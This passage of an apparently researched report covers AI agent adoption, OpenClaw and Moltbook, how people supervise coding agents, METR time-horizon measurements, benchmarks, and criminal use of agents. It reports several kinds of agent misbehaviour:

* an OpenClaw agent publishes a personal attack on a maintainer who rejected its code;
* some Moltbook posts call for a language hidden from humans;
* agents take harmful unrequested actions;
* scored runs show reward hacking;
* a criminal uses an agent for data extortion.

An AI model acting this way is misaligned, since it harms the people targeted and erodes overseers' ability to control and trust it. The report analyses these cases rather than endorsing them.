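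Depending on what counts as use, agents could be in use at most large companies, at two in five of them, or in only a small minority of departments. All three answers fit well with the prediction that adoption across the economy will be slow, but are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody needs agents. Financial results are also modest so far. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI of any kind, about the same as the year before, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

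### Projects that companies scaled back

Like Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff's union objected that call volumes were rising, and within weeks the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It had evidently planned on savings that the system had not yet delivered.

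Reliable counts of cancelled agent projects are hard to find. The most quoted figure is a forecast from the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits and weak risk controls. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic" products offered real agents, and that the rest had relabelled older software. If that is roughly right, some of the cancelled projects and some of the adoption reported in surveys never involved agents.

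Several early adopters have narrowed their plans without giving up. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, looked at Adobe, Salesforce, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan and the IT services company Kyndryl. These companies found that agents are worthwhile when a company deploys fewer of them, gives them specific tasks and measures the results strictly, and that departments must be willing to redesign their work from scratch. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electric motors.

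Companies may also have become more cautious about what they let agents do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. Opinion rarely moves that far in a month, so some of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents. The figures also combine current practice with plans, so companies may have postponed plans without withdrawing any permission.

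Cost has been a smaller obstacle. About one in ten of McKinsey's respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that cost had limited their organisation's use of agents, and 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the coming year.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Private users can start an agent without a budget, a legal department or a plan for redesigning work. In early 2026 a great many did so with OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Staufer and colleagues, whose Index closed just too early to include OpenClaw, write that it and the related forum Moltbook arguably drew more attention to agents, and more concern about them, than ever before.

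OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's own computer and connects to a language model of the user's choice. The user sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Depending on its access, it can read and send email, manage a calendar, control a browser and run programs. Two features set it apart from most commercial agents of the time. A timer, known as the heartbeat, starts the model at regular intervals, so the agent can act when nobody has sent it a message. A text file describes the agent's personality and values, and both the user and the agent can edit it.

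This design lets owners give the agent any access they choose, and no company is in charge of the whole arrangement. Users can also install "skills", sets of instructions and code written by strangers. Within weeks, security researchers found skills that installed malware on users' computers.

Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, though people can read it. Owners had their OpenClaw agents sign up, and the heartbeat then brought the agents back regularly to read, comment and vote. Within days the site reported about 1.5 million agents. They exchanged technical tips, complained about their owners, discussed whether they were conscious and founded a mock religion with a lobster theme. Some posts called for a private language that humans couldn't read, and people widely shared screenshots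 of these posts as evidence that agents had begun to organise themselves.

Much of this was less spontaneous than it appeared. The security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to outsiders. The records showed that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site also had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent, so a person could pose as one and post.

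Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat, the timer that starts an agent, to estimate how far people had steered the agents that did exist. An agent posts at fairly regular intervals when its owner leaves it alone, and repeated prompting makes the timing irregular. Li traced six viral phenomena back to the accounts where they started, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had the irregular timing typical of human prompting, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to judge.

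Timing is indirect evidence, and it could mislead in either direction. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a personality file in which its owner told it to preach a religion. An owner who prompts an agent at irregular times may have asked only for a post and left the content to the model. But the study does undermine the most dramatic reading of Moltbook, because the posts that alarmed people most have the least evidence of having come from agents acting alone. The routine activity of thousands of agents returning on a timer to read and comment is better evidence of what private agents do unprompted.

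In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this simple task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's own record of contributions and published a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. The agent later posted an apology.

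The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The owner said the agent ran with very little supervision, received only short messages, and wrote and published the attack without being told to. But its personality file included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely acted on its own, but nobody has been able to confirm the owner's story, and an owner who was responsible for the attack would have a reason to blame the software.

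If the story is true, a person gave the agent a general aim and a combative manner, and the agent chose the target, did the research and wrote the text. Nobody had to read the post before it went online. Shambaugh had no way of finding out whose computer the agent was running on, whereas a company that published such an attack would have had a name and an address for complaints.

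## How much do people let agents do unsupervised?

MJ Rathbun's owner claimed to have supervised the agent very little, but one case can't show how common that is. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 field study of how people supervise agents that run on its Claude models.

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and its public API. In Claude Code, it can follow a whole session and see how long the agent works alone and when the user steps in, but this is a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. The API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and studied each one separately, together with the instructions and conversation around it. This shows what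 an agent was doing at one moment, but not how long it had been running or what it did next.

### How long agents work alone

In the Claude Code data, a "turn" is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, whether because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. One turn can include many passes through the loop described earlier. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

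The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Better models alone would probably have caused jumps, so Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

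This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. Anthropic points out that in tests by the research group METR, one of the models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may work much faster, so in a 45-minute turn it could do work that would take a person many hours. Whether a model that fails half the time can handle a task also depends on how serious a failure would be. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

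### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

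These two trends are compatible. A user who is asked to approve every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request instead. Once they turn the requests off, they can only step in by interrupting. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more permissive from the start.

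The reasons people gave the agent for interrupting, as classified by Claude, also suggest that monitoring explains only some of the interruptions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user either had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, though nobody knows how many of those turns they were watching.

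Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to have the user choose between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Anthropic regards these stops as an important kind of oversight, which seems right for vague requests. They help less when an agent misunderstands something without any sign of uncertainty, because nothing then prompts it to ask.

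### A million tool calls

The API data are more reassuring. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, but coding takes many calls per job, so its share of all agents is probably smaller.

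Claude made all these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking customers' data by hand. In the cases they could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there, for example by mistaking a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from a user. The true share of calls with a human involved may therefore be well below 73%. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

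People were also less involved in harder work. Claude found a human involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which fits the argument from Amdahl's law.

Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most were low-risk, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. Many of the riskiest were probably security tests. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic can't tell whether any of the trades were real. These findings cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and other companies' customers may supervise their agents differently.

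### What has changed since February

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Each message from a user set off about ten actions on average, with about eight when the user kept control of the details and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning. The data leave out sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use and are presumably the least supervised.

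By August, Anthropic had concluded that asking users to approve each action wasn't working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. Evidently they either read plans more carefully than single commands or had stronger opinions about them.

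Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted.

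The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so if every command had needed approval from both, the combined rate would have been 89.6%, hardly better than the check alone. The testers had none of their own work at stake and may well have been more careless than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers interrupt it less. But ordinary users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to close the gap.

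Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

On August 14, 2026, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users on these plans who never change their settings therefore no longer approve every step, contrary to the prediction that people would keep doing so. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its other Claude apps. Large organisations still had to opt in at that point,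 but Anthropic planned to change that.

### When actions come faster than a person can read

Claude Code produces an average of 2,400 words per turn, according to Anthropic. An adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to read that, while the median turn lasts 45 seconds. Some users run several agents at once. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed, but still reviews each action when the agent's work affects other teams.

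Someone in this position can read everything while the agent waits, or approve without reading. Reading everything gives up most of the speed that made the agent attractive. Approving without reading keeps a person formally responsible, which may matter to an employer or a court, but the testers' results suggest that it prevents very little harm. People who direct cyberattacks or supervise weapons face the same problem, which later sections cover.

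People can control an agent without approving each step, as long as they can undo its mistakes. If an agent breaks a program, its user can usually restore an earlier version, but nobody can recall a sent email. One solution is to require approval only for irreversible actions. At the rate in the API data, that would mean about eight approval requests for every 1,000 tool calls, few enough for a person to read properly. Software would have to identify which actions are irreversible, and it would sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

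### Prescriptions in Utah

Medicine is slower, so a doctor has time to read each decision. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The system is much narrower than the agents in the AI Agent Index, but the pilot clearly shows how supervision can be loosened in stages.

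| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, after the fact |

Published accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), citing the company, reports that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and that a 10% sample is reviewed each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third. The company says a physician also continues to review every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated.

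The year-long pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. Its first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so the third can't begin before late December 2026. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions are stricter than those most coding agents face, but they are less demanding than they may seem. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so it started above the threshold. Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians would agree. Utah asks companies in its program to publish that comparison, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The safety condition can miss rare harms. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could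 still be as high as about 1 in 170 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Acne creams are probably much safer than that, but the same test would be too weak for a more dangerous drug.

The final stage, which reviews prescriptions after patients have received them, is better at finding repeated faults than single mistakes. With a 10% sample, any one bad prescription has a 90% chance of escaping review. If the same fault affects *k* patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 65% for ten patients and 90% for 22.

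Some doctors and consumer advocates oppose this kind of design. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer at the time, but Doctronic plans to have physicians check only 10% of cases in its second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

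The objection is accurate, but continuous review is only worth keeping if the reviewers stay attentive. Nolla's physicians are more likely to do so than Anthropic's testers were. They review a hundred patients over at least four weeks, or no more than 25 a week on average, while a tester could see twice as many requests in one session. Reviewing only samples makes more sense once there are too many cases for anyone to read carefully. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs, so the company has a financial reason to catch errors that no physician will see.

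## What can agents do today when they are tested?

How much supervision an agent needs depends largely on how often it fails. The most widely cited evidence is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. Agents are typically several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

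### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

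METR then puts a model in a harness and has it attempt each task six times from scratch. Software scores the results, and people review any run that looks like a reward hack, in which the agent got a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length, such as from one hour to two or from four hours to eight, adds one to the logarithm. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. With a larger *b*, the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

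### The reliable range is much shorter

METR published both a 50% and an 80% horizon for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but the 80% horizon, as tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, was only 25 minutes.

These two numbers determine the slope, *b*. At an 80% chance of success, the formula gives *b* × log₂(137/25) = ln 4, so *b* is about 0.56. Each doubling of the task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

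| Task length for a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

*Calculated from the two published horizons.*

The tasks that GPT-5 could complete 80% of the time were less than a fifth as long as the headline figure. Extrapolating the same curve to a 99% chance of success gives tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

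Success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if compounding errors were the only cause. If GPT-5 had the same chance in every minute of making a mistake that ruins the task, it would complete an eight-hour task 9% of the time, not 26%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the agent consistently completes can therefore rely on it for those tasks more than the 50% figure suggests.

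### From minutes to days

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured some models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's measured 50% horizon rose from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence range |
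|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few remained that could distinguish it from a better model, and the range of its estimated time horizon became very wide. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable and built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from November. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven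 hours is about three and a half working days, though some headlines called it a week's work.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. In Karpathy's terms, agents are gaining roughly one "nine" of reliability per step each year on this kind of work, much faster than Tesla's cars did. METR has found that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If the gap between them is still as wide as it was for GPT-5, agents will reach 80% reliability on a given length of task about nine months after they reach 50%. These trends are strong evidence against the claim that reliable agents are many years away, at least for software tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests.

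Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with agents' progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the original guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

### How exact are these figures?

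The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

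Such an error is quite possible for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

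Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, some recent horizons fell by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. In data on 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while longer tasks fit the assumption fairly well. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it barely affects growth since 2025, when the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

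METR's figures may also be too low, because people fail at long tasks too and METR leaves their failures out when it calculates how long a task takes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with actual human success rates instead of a fixed 50%, and estimates that agents would match people on this measure in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. This seems fair, since a contractor who gives up after six hours may only have decided that the pay wasn't worth it. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, much less than they grow in a single year.

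### Clean tasks and real work

METR's main caution is that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Each has complete instructions and a definite test of success, and can be done without dealing with other people. In earlier experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of software running tests on it. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less.

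OpenAI has the best data on messier work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete, without anyone stepping in, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. For comparison, the last column of the table below shows the rate that METR's formula would predict for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, assuming the same slope as GPT-5's.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from METR's formula |
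|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 86% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 77% |

*The predictions are for tasks of three and six hours.*

OpenAI's agents improved quickly but did far less well than METR's results suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

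Several things could explain the gap. Researchers often leave out context they would have to spell out in a test. They may also change their minds halfway, or ask for something that turns out to be impossible. OpenAI's measure is also strict, because a task doesn't count if a person had to help. In an earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction in six hours can still save a researcher most of a day, but only if someone is available to correct it.

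Naam (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work are 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do unaided in an ordinary job. But the exact ratios probably mean little. Naam converted the models' scores on another index into METR's units instead of using METR's own measurements of these models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the requests in a company are impossible as stated, even a perfect agent will complete only 80% of them, however short the tasks are.

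Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models as agents on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. An agent that falls short of that standard can still be worth using, since an employee can correct its drafts. But it can't yet replace the employee, which Karpathy's stricter definition of an agent requires.

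People get more done with better agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months after Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot was small and tested one task, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the better results came from better participants.

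OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents very valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI pays much less than list price because it runs its own models, and few other companies could afford to use agents on this scale.

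### Two very large rewrites

The largest jobs engineers have given agents are much longer than anything METR tests. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Microsoft's GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports that one engineer did most of the directing, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

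These projects don't show that agents have a time horizon of a year. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and engineers can divide much of a rewrite into parts that agents convert separately. A rewrite also comes with a more complete specification than most projects have, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Agents can compare the two and correct their own mistakes.

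The human role was still very different from ordinary programming. Bun's agents converted almost 49,000 lines a day on average. The engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to get through them all in an eight-hour day. When agents work that fast, a supervisor can only plan the work, set up the tests and investigate failures, and has to trust the tests for everything else.

### Freelance projects, computer use, a shop and a cyber range

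Other benchmarks measure work outside programming. Many of their best-known results date from before mid-2026, so they are only a starting point for judging what the latest models can do.

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 at 1.7%. Half of the projects had taken freelancers 11.5 hours or more. The curve worked out above would give GPT-5 about a 21% chance at a software task of that length, so agents did much worse on these projects than length alone would explain. Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality. An agent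 can easily overlook such problems if it has no good way to watch the video or inspect the 3D model it has made.

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer with a mouse and keyboard, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. In April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% on a revised version, slightly above the human score. But the typical task takes a person only about two minutes, while the best agents could by then complete about half of software tasks that take a person several hours. Agents were therefore still much worse at using screens than at working with code.

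For Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In spring 2025, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money. In a second phase later that year, newer models ran shops in three cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to better tools and to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a vending machine of their own, persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock.

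Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in February 2026, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Hardly anyone in the simulation tries to trick the agent as persistently as the reporters did, so a good score is weak evidence that it would cope with real customers.

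Agents have made some of their fastest progress in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The network had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

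### What agents still do badly

Agents are weakest at work that requires judgement. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But agents are improving at this work too, from a lower starting point. METR rated Anthropic's recent Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

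In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless output. They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra covered in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The difference is probably due partly to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best when software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It says progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

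Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though programmers can test that code automatically. Perhaps writing it is harder because the code has to be fast as well as correct and work across many machines, while monitoring is mostly reading records and reporting problems. A manager who has seen an agent do one of these jobs well therefore has little basis for trusting it with the other, even though both belong to the same company and the same broad profession.

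## What do criminals do with agents?

Criminals can use agents that are too unreliable for office work, because a criminal who can attack hundreds of organisations needs an agent to succeed only occasionally, while a company usually needs each job done well. Criminals also don't need anyone's permission to leave an agent unsupervised. These differences help explain why some criminals have handed whole operations over to agents so quickly.

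### From writing aid to operator

Criminals first used language models much as everyone else did. They had a model translate a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away passwords) or fix a piece of code, and did the rest themselves.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data, rather than locking files as ordinary ransomware does, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The agent looked for vulnerable networks, helped to break into them and decided which data to copy. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

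Anthropic banned the accounts but did not publicly identify the criminal or say how much the victims had paid. A person directed this operation, so the agent had less autonomy than some later agents. Anthropic worried most that one person could now do the work of a criminal team.

Google's reports show how hackers' use of AI changed over the following months. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. Another Google report still found attackers only "beginning to show interest" in building agents. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called the language model "no longer merely a passive advisor but an active participant" in attacks.

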